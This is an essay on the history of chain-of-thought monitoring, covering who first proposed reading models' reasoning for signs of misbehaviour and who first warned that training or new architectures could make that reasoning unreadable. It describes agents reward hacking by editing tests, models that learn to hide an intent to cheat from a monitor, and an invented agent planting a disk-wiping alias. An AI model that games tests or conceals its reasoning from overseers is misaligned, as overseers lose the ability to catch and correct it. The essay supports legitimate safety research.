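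In one of their test cases, an agent was asked to create a few text files. In its thoughts, it proposed adding "a useful alias" to the user's settings, but in the next lines of its plan it called the alias malicious. The command would have made a common administrative instruction delete the whole disk. Given this material, the monitor scored the action 10.2 out of 100, on the grounds that it had nothing to do with the task and modified system files.

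The researchers wrote all the bad outputs by hand, including the thoughts, so the confession in this one was their own. The monitor's high detection rate is therefore little evidence of whether a real agent would reveal a harmful plan in its reasoning. Some of the thoughts contained no confession. In one example they gave the monitor for guidance, the agent names one website in its thoughts as the source on Amazon's chief executive, but its command opens a different, suspicious address. A monitor that read only the thoughts would have missed the problem, but one that read both the thoughts and the command could notice the mismatch.

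The measured benefit of the "thoughts" is also smaller and less direct than the word "demonstration" might suggest. The closest test removed the agent's previous output, which contained an earlier command as well as earlier thoughts. The monitor still caught 98.6% of the bad outputs, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell by almost five percentage points, to 77.4%. The previous output seems to have helped the monitor avoid false alarms, probably because the task description alone often did not make clear what counted as normal behaviour.

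Even so, Naihin and colleagues had put claim 2 into practice, while Lanham had only described it. They did not study whether the reasoning was faithful. They suggested using such a monitor as a training signal, with larger penalties for malicious failures than for innocent ones, but did not discuss the risk that this might teach an agent to hide its intentions.

### OpenAI and the name

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1 in a post called *Learning to Reason with LLMs*. It had decided to show users a summary of the model's reasoning and hide the original. In explaining why, it called a hidden chain of thought "a unique opportunity for monitoring models". OpenAI said that if the text was faithful and legible, the company could use it to "read the mind" of the model, and might in future check it for signs that the model was manipulating a user. OpenAI added that for this to work, it could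 not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or please users.

The abstract of the 2025 paper opens with a very similar thought, that AI systems that "think" in human language offer "a unique opportunity for AI safety" because people can monitor their chains of thought for the intent to misbehave. Both the abstract and the o1 post call the opportunity unique, and both use "monitor" where Lanham had mostly written "oversight". "Unique opportunity" is a common phrase, so the match could be a coincidence, but six of the paper's 41 authors were from OpenAI, and one of them, Jakub Pachocki, was already its chief scientist when the o1 post appeared.

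The texts differ in how firmly they make the case. OpenAI wrote that it might wish to monitor its models' chain of thought. The statement also served to justify a commercial decision, since OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the chain of thought. The 2025 paper makes a recommendation to the whole industry and immediately concedes that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

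OpenAI had already begun monitoring a model's reasoning. In the o1 system card, under the heading "CoT Deception Monitoring", it reported running a monitor over the model's chains of thought and answers for roughly 100,000 artificial prompts. The monitor flagged about 0.8% of the responses as deceptive. The report was brief and the results were early, but OpenAI had applied claim 2 to a reasoning model half a year before the study that usually gets the credit.

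That study, by Baker and colleagues, came in March 2025. They had found that as they scaled up reinforcement learning, their agents discovered more complex ways of cheating that were harder to detect. Until then, the only general remedy had been to have people check the agents' work, which would become impractical as that work grew much longer and more complicated. They called reasoning models "a promising new avenue for monitoring". They had GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, read a stronger model's chain of thought on coding tasks, and it caught far more cheating than it did from actions and outputs alone. Naihin and colleagues had not made this comparison. Baker and colleagues also tried penalising the model for its bad thoughts.

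The term "CoT monitoring" first appeared on arXiv in this study by Baker and colleagues, but it was only partly new. In the o1 post, OpenAI had already mentioned "the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring" as one of its reasons for hiding the model's reasoning. Baker and colleagues gave a short name to a method with strong results. About 30 papers used the term within a year, according to a 2026 history of the subject.

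### The history by Hase and Potts

Peter Hase and Christopher Potts of Stanford University published that history between March and July 2026. They wanted to explain how a research field could appear in "such apparent maturity". They observe that an agenda paper with dozens of authors normally follows years of slow progress, but the 2025 joint paper came four months after the first mention of "CoT monitoring" on arXiv.

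Hase and Potts trace two lines of work that were eventually combined. One, which includes work by Hendrycks and colleagues, concerns monitoring systems in operation. The other, from early work on rationales through Camburu to Wei, concerns explanations in ordinary language. They credit Lanham with developing the combined idea in 2022 and Naihin and colleagues with first demonstrating it, but give more weight to the demonstration, which they call the landmark.

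Hase and Potts suggest that a long pause followed because CoT monitoring had to wait for models like o1. A large review published six days after o1 found that writing out reasoning helped the models of the time mainly with mathematics, logic and coding, so researchers may have seen little connection between the chain of thought and the dangerous things a model might do. As an example, Hase and Potts mention an influential December 2023 study of untrusted AI systems, in which Greenblatt and colleagues monitored code without reading any chain of thought. The example is a good one because Greenblatt had published on hidden reasoning only two months earlier, so he evidently knew the idea but did not use it in that study.

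They suspect that the idea originated in informal conversations among researchers, probably in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, but write that "we may never know the true story".

Hase and Potts thank David Bau and Tomek Korbak for conversations about the piece. Bau co-authored the paper they call the first demonstration, and Korbak is first author of the 2025 paper. These conversations were reasonable, since historians of recent work should talk to the people who did it, and the two men's interests differ somewhat. Bau benefits if the 2023 monitor is a landmark, while Korbak, if anything, loses a little credit when readers learn how much work came before his.

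Anyone can check in the 2023 paper that AgentMonitor read an agent's thoughts, so that claim doesn't depend on Bau's word. His involvement matters more to the claim that it was the *first* such system, because that depends on how widely Hase and Potts searched, and a conversation with Bau would naturally bring his own paper to their attention. Hase and Potts also write that monitoring the chain of thought improved the monitor's ability to catch unsafe behaviour. Naihin and colleagues did not measure this, and their closest figures suggest fewer false alarms.

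The history also leaves out the Visible Thoughts Project, Ought, the paper by Roger and Greenblatt, and OpenAI's 2024 remarks on monitoring. Including them makes the pause between November 2023 and March 2025 look shorter and the speed of the 2025 paper less puzzling. The paper appeared four months after the proposal was first named, but the proposal had been in print for three years, and some of the paper's authors had already worked on it.

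### Independent invention or descent

Lanham would have priority whether or not the 2025 authors got the idea from her. If they did, even through several other people and without knowing it was hers, their argument comes from her post. If they would have reached it had she never written anything, they invented it independently, and her post made less difference to what happened in 2025.

Borrowing an idea tends to leave traces, such as a citation, an acknowledgment, a shared colleague or an unusual term. People who think of an idea independently are more likely to use different words and start from different problems. They also often do so at about the same time, because some event has made the idea easier to think of. Here there were two such events, the success of chain-of-thought prompting in early 2022 and the release of o1 in 2024.

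Naihin and colleagues seem to have invented AgentMonitor independently. They began with the need to test software safely, compared their situation to that of the biologists who set rules for genetic engineering in 1975, and took their list of dangers from computer security. They don't cite Lanham, MIRI or Ought. That proves little by itself, but nothing else in the paper suggests that they had read Lanham's post. AutoGPT already displayed its thoughts next to every command, so anyone building a monitor for it would have had to make an effort to leave those thoughts out.

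Lanham's links to the 2025 paper are much closer. In her post she thanked six people for conversations, including Evan Hubinger and Owain Evans, who are both among the 2025 paper's 41 authors. Neither Lanham nor anyone who wrote the AgentMonitor paper is on that list. Hubinger and Ethan Perez, another of the 41, later co-wrote her 2023 study of faithfulness. The 2025 paper also uses her term, calling its central theoretical idea the "externalized reasoning property". Someone else could have put those words together, but borrowing is more likely because at least three of her former collaborators or discussion partners are among the authors. The borrowing may have been unconscious, and the term could have reached Korbak and Balesni through people who no longer remembered where it came from.

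Hubinger may also have influenced Lanham. According to MIRI, Hubinger's earlier proposals were among those that already assumed AIs would have readable thoughts. He could have given Lanham part of the idea in 2022 and later received a more developed version back.

OpenAI researchers also drew on Ought's work. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), they rewarded a model for correct reasoning steps and cited Ought's post when explaining why this might be safer. They included Bowen Baker, as well as Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, who both later endorsed the 2025 paper. Baker had therefore been close to this literature for two years when he published on CoT monitoring. But the 2023 study used the reasoning to train the model, which differs considerably from leaving the reasoning untrained and monitoring it.

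The only other evidence is testimony about conversations. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, welcomed Baker's study in a LessWrong post, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). He described it as the first steps of a research agenda he had sketched, and wrote that he had been trying to get people to do such work since 2023. A comment below the post, apparently also his, refers to "internal discussions" in 2023 and probably earlier about what would happen if developers trained bad thoughts away. This supports Hase and Potts's suspicion, though Kokotajlo was recalling his own foresight after the event.

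Rohin Shah gave a similar account in the LessWrong discussion of the 2025 paper. He remembered that many people at OpenAI had wanted to keep training pressure off the chain of thought for safety reasons, and that he had argued about this with Kokotajlo. Another participant also remembered safety researchers being divided in this way. At least two of the paper's co-authors were therefore debating how to treat a model's reasoning well before the paper, though Shah did not remember whether the argument took place before or after Kokotajlo left OpenAI. Dated messages or early drafts could establish who said what first, but none of the people involved appears to have published any.

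## Where the argument that hard reasoning must be written down comes from

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is useful only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Lanham hoped developers could build models that did so. Under Claim 3 of the 2025 paper, ordinary models can be expected to do so on hard enough tasks, because they can't do all the work without writing. Computer scientists had worked out the limit behind this claim, mostly without any interest in oversight. Safety researchers then applied it to oversight, and Fabien Roger had put together nearly the whole argument by 2023.

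### How many steps fit in one pass

Within a single pass through a transformer, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never from higher layers back to lower ones. A model with 100 layers can therefore do about 100 steps in a row, each using the result of the one before. A longer prompt gives the model more tokens to process at once, but it doesn't increase the number of steps it can do in a row.

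Each token the model writes can go through all 100 layers again, so after 1,000 tokens the longest possible chain has about 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 steps.

Suppose a model has to square a number, divide the result by a large fixed number and keep the remainder, then repeat this with each new remainder until it has done 1,000 rounds. Cryptographers believe there is no real shortcut if nobody knows the factors of the fixed number. Even if a model with 100 layers managed one round per layer, it would finish only 100 rounds in a single pass. If it writes down each remainder, it can start the next round from there.

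By contrast, the model can add up 1,000 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. So "hard" in claim 3 means only that a task needs many consecutive steps. A task that is difficult because it requires obscure knowledge may need no writing.

The figure of 100,000 is an upper limit, because many tokens in ordinary prose do little to advance a calculation. Roger suggested assuming that one token in ten helps, which would reduce the example to about 10,000 steps.

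A "layer" is also an imprecise unit, because one layer can do more computation than another. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) instead counted elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Their measure, *opaque serial depth*, is the length of the longest path a computation can take without passing through something people can read. They calculated upper bounds ranging from 4,490 to 11,662 operations for Google's Gemma 3 models.

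Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer, using a similar measure:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token internally, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 layers, d = 8,192 and S = 131,072, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. The depth is proportional to the number of layers, but doubling the length of the text would add only 100.

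### What the theorems prove

In 2021 Nye and colleagues introduced the "scratchpad", on which a model writes intermediate steps before it answers. They observed that a model "cannot adapt the amount of compute" it uses within one pass. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) identifies this remark as a precursor of later formal limits. Hahn had already proved in 2020 that a simplified transformer cannot tell whether the number of ones is odd or even in strings of every length.

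In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), Feng and colleagues studied a type of arithmetic problem that can be of any length. They proved that for any fixed number of layers, some of these problems are too long for a transformer of reasonable width to answer directly. If it writes out the solution, five layers are enough for problems of this type at any length. The proof assumes that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a widely believed conjecture that, roughly, circuits of fixed depth cannot do everything that circuits can do when their depth grows slowly with the input.

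Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied how the amount a transformer writes affects which problems it can solve. If the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, writing barely helps. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, which reads symbols one by one and tracks which of a fixed set of states it is in. With a polynomial number of tokens, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The results showing what writing makes possible assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard architecture.

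The theorem that Korbak and colleagues cite came a few months later. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, considered a transformer whose number of layers stays fixed as the input grows, and which stores each number with a fixed number of bits. They proved two results:

- Without a chain of thought, it can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. Telling odd from even numbers of ones is outside this class.
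- If it writes T(n) tokens for an input of length n, where T is a polynomial, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T(n) gates can solve. In their notation, SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n), log n, 1], where "log n" describes how the model's width grows and "1" means that its precision stays constant.

Under these assumptions, writing makes a transformer strictly more powerful, and proving this requires no conjecture. If the precision can grow with the logarithm of the input's length, the result again depends on a conjecture about circuits. The theorem also allows a different set of weights for each input length, and it shows only that suitable weights exist, so training might not find them.

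Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow five objects through a series of shuffles. Without a chain of thought, their accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing. With one, even shallow models did well. More recently, *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that small transformers solved similar problems perfectly at every length with a chain of thought and fell to chance when the researchers erased it. Reasoning models whose weights anyone can download also fell back to the baseline without their chains. This is good evidence that models need to write out their reasoning on tasks designed to be serial.

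None of these results proves that people can understand what the model writes. In Li and colleagues' proof, the transformer imitates a circuit by writing the value of one gate at a time, so its chain of thought is a string of zeros and ones. A reader who didn't know the circuit couldn't tell what the model was computing. The proof would also work if the model wrote two English words in place of zero and one.

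The tokens have to carry information. In an earlier experiment by Wei and colleagues, a model that wrote a row of dots in place of its reasoning did no better than one that answered immediately. Li and colleagues explain that this is because dots carry no intermediate result back to the model's first layer. But a code that people can't read would carry one back as well as English does.

The theorems also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but a real model has a fixed number of layers and faces tasks of limited size. No theorem gives the number of serial steps needed to plan a theft. If 50 are enough, a model with 100 layers might plan one without writing anything down.

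### From computation to oversight

Lanham suggested building models with fewer layers before any of these theorems about writing appeared, and her suggestion added the link between depth and oversight. But she meant it as one way to build a special kind of model, and she did not estimate how many steps a dangerous plan would need or argue that ordinary models were already shallow enough.

Roger made that argument in a short post in late 2022, then more fully in *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* (2023). He hypothesized that the first AIs able to do all cognitive work would have language models at their core, that these models would be unable to find in a single pass an effective plan to defeat humanity, and that they would solve complex tasks by writing English.

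In support of the hypothesis about planning, Roger expected models built before 2030 to have fewer than 2,000 layers, because deeper ones would cost too much to train, and he guessed that a plan to defeat humanity would take more than 2,000 serial steps. For comparison, he estimated that a person goes through over 100,000 serial steps to think of a complex deception, since that takes minutes and a neuron takes about a millisecond to fire. The comparison is loose, and Roger conceded that a trained network might plan more efficiently than a brain and that an AI with superhuman hacking skills might not need much of a plan.

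His guess about depth has held up so far. Sheffield and colleagues found that no open-weight model that reasons in text had an opaque depth above 17,000 operations. That is about a tenth of what their formula gives for 2,000 layers at the width and text length used above. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's current models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues don't know why, but think greater depth may have contributed.

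Roger also explained why the text should stay readable. A model learns how to reason from human writing, so English is the easiest language for it to reason in. To turn its vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens into a more efficient private language, it would have to relearn how to read and write, and he thought reinforcement learning was probably too weak to cause this. He said stronger reinforcement learning was one way he could be wrong. Companies have since relied on it heavily to train reasoning models, so this part of his case looks weaker than it did in 2023.

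Roger explained where he differed from Lanham's post. She wanted the written reasoning to include every important step and to be the real cause of the answer. He thought less would be enough for overseers if the model was "computationally incapable of skipping all relevant steps" on extremely hard tasks. Such a model might still invent reasons for its answers to easy questions, but it could not plan a catastrophe without writing down some of the plan. Korbak later made a similar point when complaining about faithfulness tests on easy tasks.

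### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues begin by arguing that a model would probably have to plan to carry out a sophisticated cyberattack or secretly copy its own weights to another computer. Planning requires working memory to hold intermediate results. According to the depth argument, a transformer must keep these results in its chain of thought. People can usually read them because the model learned a "natural language prior" in pretraining.

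The *externalized reasoning property* combines the two points but keeps them distinct. Transformers "must" use the chain of thought on hard tasks, which the architecture forces, and people can understand it "by default", which training only encourages. In his talk, Korbak merged the two by claiming that transformers "must use legible chain-of-thought" on such tasks, but the architecture doesn't require the text to be legible.

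Korbak and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why a model might reveal its reasoning. It might be unable to do the task without writing, which they call *necessity*, or it might tend to write its reasoning down even when it doesn't need to, which they call *propensity*. An agent needs hardly any reasoning to follow a web page's instructions to pay a fraudster, so a monitor that catches it is probably relying on propensity. A model that sabotages a research project for weeks while keeping its excuses consistent may well need to write some of its reasoning down.

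The distinction matters most when the monitor finds nothing. If a task requires no written reasoning, finding nothing is weak evidence of safety, because the model could have done its harmful reasoning internally. It is better evidence when the task does require written reasoning, though the incriminating part might still be missing or unreadable.

### What the 2025 version added

The 2025 argument combines a complexity result, models' tendency to use natural language and a conclusion about safety. Roger had already made an informal version of it by counting layers. Korbak and colleagues added the theorem, but it supports the step that was least in doubt. The weaker step, in both 2023 and 2025, was the claim that dangerous plans need more reasoning than one pass allows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since given that claim some theoretical support, pointing out that under widely believed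 conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve certain general planning problems. Like the theorem, that result concerns problems whose size grows without limit.

The distinction between necessity and propensity is a more useful addition. Roger relied on something like it when he dismissed invented reasons on easy tasks, but Korbak and colleagues named both and explained how useful monitoring is in each case. They also made a bolder claim. Roger had given his hypotheses a probability of about 20%, conditional on AI able to do all cognitive work arriving before 2030. In 2025, he and his co-authors said that current AI systems had the externalized reasoning property.

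Roger, unlike Lanham, is listed as an author on the paper. He has the best claim to have made this argument first, though his place in the alphabetical part of the author list doesn't reflect this. Marius Hobbhahn, who commented on drafts of Roger's 2023 post, is also listed.

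## Who first warned that readable reasoning could be lost

Even if a model has to write down its reasoning on hard tasks, the text may not stay useful to a monitor. Training can make the text uninformative (claim 4), and a new architecture can make it unnecessary (claim 5). Versions of both warnings had been published by August 2022. The advice to developers in claim 6 came later, and the 2025 paper contributed more to that advice than to either warning.

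### Training against a detector

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published the core of claim 4 in June 2022 as point 27 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. MIRI's later edition of the list words the point as "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argued that when developers train a model against "a detector of unaligned thoughts", some of the pressure improves the thoughts and some of it makes the bad ones harder to detect.

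For example, suppose a coding agent earns 1 point whenever its program passes a set of tests. Honest work succeeds 30% of the time, so it earns 0.3 points on average. Editing the tests always earns 1 point, so training strengthens the cheating. The developers then deduct 0.8 points whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in the agent's written reasoning. Open cheating now earns only 0.2 points, less than honest work, as the developers wanted. But cheating without writing down the plan still earns the full point.

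Training can only strengthen what the agent already does sometimes, so the deduction may work if the agent never cheats silently. It may also work if cheating takes so much reasoning that the agent has to write some of it down, unless the agent finds a wording that the monitor doesn't recognise.

Yudkowsky has the best claim to the general argument, but he was not writing about chains of thought and did not propose protecting readable reasoning. Point 27 is in a part of the list about how hard it is to understand a network's internal numbers, and it applies to detectors of any kind. He also had little confidence in words, which he thought "only trace our real thoughts".

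Two months later, Lanham gave a similar warning about her own suggestion. She thought that training a model to reason acceptably might amount to "optimizing against our interpretability technique". Her wording is close to Yudkowsky's, and she told a commenter that she had read his list. She probably got the warning from him, although she could have thought of it herself.

The first person to propose claims 1 and 2 together therefore also saw the danger described in claim 4, but she left open the option of supervising chains of thought. Korbak and colleagues do much the same, because they worry that firmly committing to leave chains of thought alone would rule out forms of supervision that could make models substantially safer.

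### Drift from ordinary language

A commenter replying to Lanham in August 2022 predicted another part of claim 4. The commenter wrote that if developers trained a model on whether its conclusions were correct, its reasoning would drift away from human language. The model would do better by packing more information into each token than people do. Its reasoning might also need to express things people rarely put into words, such as the many fuzzy correlations a language model learns. Penalising departures from normal English would not necessarily help, because the text might keep only the appearance of human reasoning.

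Researchers already knew about the effect. Korbak and colleagues cite studies from 2020 and 2022 as evidence that language models can drift away from legible English when developers fine-tune them on outcomes. The 2020 study was about communication between AI agents, and the 2022 study was about fine-tuning a model without making it forget what it had learned. Tomek Korbak led the 2022 study, so he had worked on drift years before he wrote about monitoring. The commenter's contribution was to see what drift would mean for someone overseeing a model by reading its reasoning.

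There is now some evidence of drift in leading models. Techno 之王 (2026), in *人类，越来越难理解AI*, summarised a podcast with Bronson Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research who has read many chains of thought unavailable to the public. Schoen found that words such as "craft", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" became far more common during training than they are in normal English. He estimated that they kept roughly their usual meaning a third of the time, and he could not tell what they meant in the other cases. A model might write a phrase like "disclaimer illusions" in the middle of a maths problem and then carry on with the maths.

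Schoen's explanation was that nothing in training pushes the chain of thought towards standard English, but that may be only part of the cause. A researcher found that versions of a model saved before its safety training lacked the most extreme repetition of such words, so the safety training may have contributed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor. The commenter was right that drift can happen, but outcome-based training does not always cause it.

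### The experiment at OpenAI

Baker and colleagues tested the warning about training pressure in March 2025. They first showed that GPT-4o could read a stronger model's chain of thought and catch it cheating. They then used GPT-4o's verdicts in training, so that the stronger model lost reward for thoughts about cheating. They found that a model under this pressure can learn to hide its intention to cheat and keep cheating, which still earns it the full reward.

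This gives Baker and colleagues the strongest case for having demonstrated claim 4, at least for direct pressure on the reasoning. Five of the study's nine authors were later among the joint paper's 41: Baker, David Farhi, Aleksander Mądry, Jakub Pachocki and Wojciech Zaremba. A sixth, Leo Gao, was among the people Lanham had thanked for conversations in 2022. He is a possible link between her post and OpenAI's work, although the acknowledgement does not show what they discussed.

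Korbak and colleagues also credit the study with a less obvious worry, that developers may accidentally select for silent cheating even if they never penalise the reasoning. Suppose developers use the monitor only to find flaws in their training tasks. Whenever a model writes about a flaw it is exploiting, they fix the flaw and train again. After many rounds, the remaining flaws are the ones that models exploit without mentioning them.

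Other indirect pressures are harder to trace to anyone. For example, if the people who rate a model's answers can see its chain of thought, they may give higher ratings when the reasoning looks pleasant. Training the model on those ratings then puts pressure on the reasoning, even if the reward system never takes it as input.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion of the 2025 paper thought its authors had badly underestimated such effects. Users could get Google's Gemini to reason in emoji and Anthropic's Claude to reason in Spanish about an English question, though neither helps the model find the answer. The participant concluded that training models to give helpful answers also shapes their reasoning. Another participant replied that most reasoning models learn to follow instructions before reinforcement learning starts, and keep some of the habit. When told to write "think" 20 times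 and nothing else, an ordinary DeepSeek model did so, but the company's reasoning model R1 was likely to think for over a minute.

Someone later added a more worrying result to the thread. Researchers had trained a model using a judge that couldn't see the model's chain of thought or the code it ran. The model stopped mentioning its cheating in its chain of thought but kept cheating. If this happens generally, developers can damage monitorability even when they follow the advice not to train on the chain of thought.

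### What safety researchers used to recommend

Claim 4 gives developers a reason to reward results and leave the reasoning alone. A few years earlier, much of the published work on safety recommended the opposite. Jacob Hilton recalled in the same LessWrong discussion that safety researchers used to agree on prioritising process-based training, because it rewards a model for acting on reasons that people endorse. He quoted a statement of Anthropic's views on AI safety, a 2022 DeepMind paper on maths problems, and OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper, and Baker, who co-wrote OpenAI's, are among the joint paper's 41 authors.

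Hilton thought the idea had gone out of fashion mainly because outcome-based training worked better. Outcome-based training had also not yet produced the opaque reasoning its critics feared. Models trained this way cheated a lot, but usually did so openly in their chains of thought, provided nobody trained them not to.

Rohin Shah disagreed with this history. He pointed out that some people at OpenAI had preferred outcome-based training because they wanted to keep training pressure off the chain of thought. He said that perhaps five to ten of the thousands of employees at Google DeepMind, where he works, favoured process-based training for safety reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo remembered it the same way. He wrote that some safety researchers had tried to resist outcome-based training, but most had not, and that they had never agreed on this as widely as they now agreed on CoT monitorability.

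Kokotajlo had thought that both kinds of training were worth exploring separately but that mixing them would be bad. As the invented example shows, an agent rewarded for results learns to cheat, and if its thoughts are penalised as well, it learns to keep quiet about cheating. A purely process-based agent would gain nothing from editing the tests, since nobody would reward it for passing them. But Kokotajlo did not expect such agents to be good enough to compete.

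Shah still favoured process-based training for some purposes and had recently helped publish an experiment on it. He cared more about long tasks whose results are hard to judge than about short ones with checkable answers. His position is compatible with claim 4, because a supervisor can reward an agent's individual actions without scoring the thoughts behind them.

The arguments against Hilton's view took place largely inside companies, so anyone who read only the published work would conclude that Hilton was right. OpenAI did not publicly explain why it left the chain of thought alone until it announced o1, and by then it had presumably been doing so for some time.

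The testimony has weaknesses. Shah's knowledge of OpenAI is second-hand, though Kokotajlo worked there. Both were looking back after claim 4 had become popular, and people easily remember a successful idea as having been around early. But Shah was crediting people at a rival company, which makes his account more believable.

Under the usual rules of priority, an unpublished argument earns no credit, because outsiders cannot check it or build on it. Yet these arguments may have had a larger effect than anything in print. If they persuaded OpenAI to leave o1's reasoning unscored, they helped create the readable chains of thought that the 2025 paper recommends preserving. Anyone assigning credit by counterfactual contribution would want to include the people who made these arguments, but Shah did not name them.

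### Models that reason without text

A reply to the commenter who predicted drift contains an early form of claim 5. Its writer thought the long-term trend in AI was towards training whole systems at once, with intermediate steps that people cannot interpret. The writer thought developers might gain a little by adding readable components such as a chain of thought, but a bigger system without them would eventually outperform theirs. The writer's main hope was that AI might transform the economy through fields such as mathematics and programming, where people can easily write down their reasoning.

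Kokotajlo did more than the writer of that reply to make the danger well known. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company gives its AI a way to think in vectors (which researchers often call "neuralese") as well as in text. The AI becomes more capable, but its overseers can no longer simply read its thoughts.

Developers are attracted to models that pass on their reasoning as vectors instead of words because a vector can hold far more information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits. A vector of 8,192 numbers, each stored with 16 bits, can hold up to 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits, about 8,400 times as much. A model uses only part of that capacity, but it may still lose a great deal whenever it has to pass on its reasoning as a single token.

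Researchers had already built models that can do some of their reasoning without writing it down. In December 2024 Hao and colleagues trained a language model to feed its final internal vector back in as the next input without first turning it into a word. In February 2025 Geiping and colleagues presented a model that runs the same block of layers repeatedly before it writes a token. With a four-layer block run 32 times, such a model can take 128 consecutive steps without writing anything. Both groups were trying to improve reasoning, not to warn that it could become unreadable. The 2025 paper cites both studies to show that the threat is practical, but none of these researchers is among its 41 authors.

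The effect on monitoring may be less drastic than the paper suggests. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that looped models, which reuse their layers, were not substantially harder to monitor as a group than ordinary models of the same size or depth. Adding loops did make one small model harder to monitor on some tasks. The researchers told it to conceal a factor that decided its answer, then checked whether its chain of thought revealed the factor anyway. Doubling its loops from four to eight lowered its monitorability score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science. On some other tasks the effect was weaker or different.

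Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared models that reason in text with models that reason partly or wholly in vectors. They planted hints, such as a leaked answer, and tested whether a monitor could detect that the model had relied on them. The monitor's success depended more on the task and on its access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in text. This is encouraging for companies that can inspect their own models, but it is little evidence about the most dangerous cases, because copying a leaked answer takes hardly any reasoning and claim 5 matters most for long plans.

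Fewer researchers have worked on preventing neuralese than on keeping training pressure off the chain of thought. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* suggests that this may be because nobody is sure what technical work would help. It proposes looking for architectures that move more of the reasoning into text, much as Lanham had suggested building models with fewer layers.

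The question now extends beyond experimental models. In September 2026, Marcus (2026) relayed in *Red Alert* a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI was trying a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking. draganover (2026) writes in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. If so, the looping is probably limited, given what Pachocki has said about the depth of OpenAI's current models.

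### What developers should do about it

OpenAI's 2024 statement about o1 concerned its own models. In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research and later one of the joint paper's 41 authors, published a plan for developers in general to follow if very capable AI arrived within a few years. One of its priorities was to keep building models whose chains of thought are faithful and legible to people. Two months later, Baker and colleagues gave developers an experimental reason not to penalise models for bad thoughts.

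Hobbhahn had therefore stated the aim of claim 6 half a year before the joint paper. Korbak and colleagues added a procedure for measuring, publishing and weighing monitorability. They asked developers to publish their methods and the limitations of their tests along with the scores. A company that deployed a model with a new architecture and no monitorable chain of thought might explain that decision in the system card. A company could stop running tests that turned out to have no safety value for a particular use.

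They also listed tests that researchers could develop. One would measure how well a model does hard tasks without writing out its reasoning. Another is the editing test that Lanham proposed in 2022 and tried in 2023. Researchers could also ask a second model to judge how clear the text is, or have a red team try to get bad behaviour past the monitor.

OpenAI took up the call for standard tests and published its evaluations in December 2025. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), including Baker, then released most of the datasets and the code for the main score, g-mean², in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. Other companies can now run the same tests. The score is the square of a geometric mean, which equals the share of bad cases a monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and clears 80% of the innocent ones scores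 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0 because it clears no innocent cases.

Publishing a monitorability score does not oblige a company to act on it. OpenAI released Astra while disclosing in the system card that its standard evaluations showed lower monitorability than for earlier models. This is consistent with the 2025 paper's mild advice. Outsiders know about the decline because OpenAI reported it, but they cannot tell how much it affected the decision to release the model. Some researchers want a stricter rule and have proposed banning recurrent architectures. Others would prefer better tools for reading a model's internal states.

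### How the warnings have fared

In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a report on how oversight of AI systems might degrade, drawing on 25 interviews with experts. It introduced the report in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. By December it had results from its own tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

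One of the tests is close to the 2025 paper's suggestion of measuring what models can do without writing. The researchers gave models maths problems and did not let them write out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on the results, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and solving maths problems silently does not show that a model could silently plan a deception. Still, the result weakens the argument that serious misbehaviour has to show up in the text, because models can now do several times more reasoning silently.

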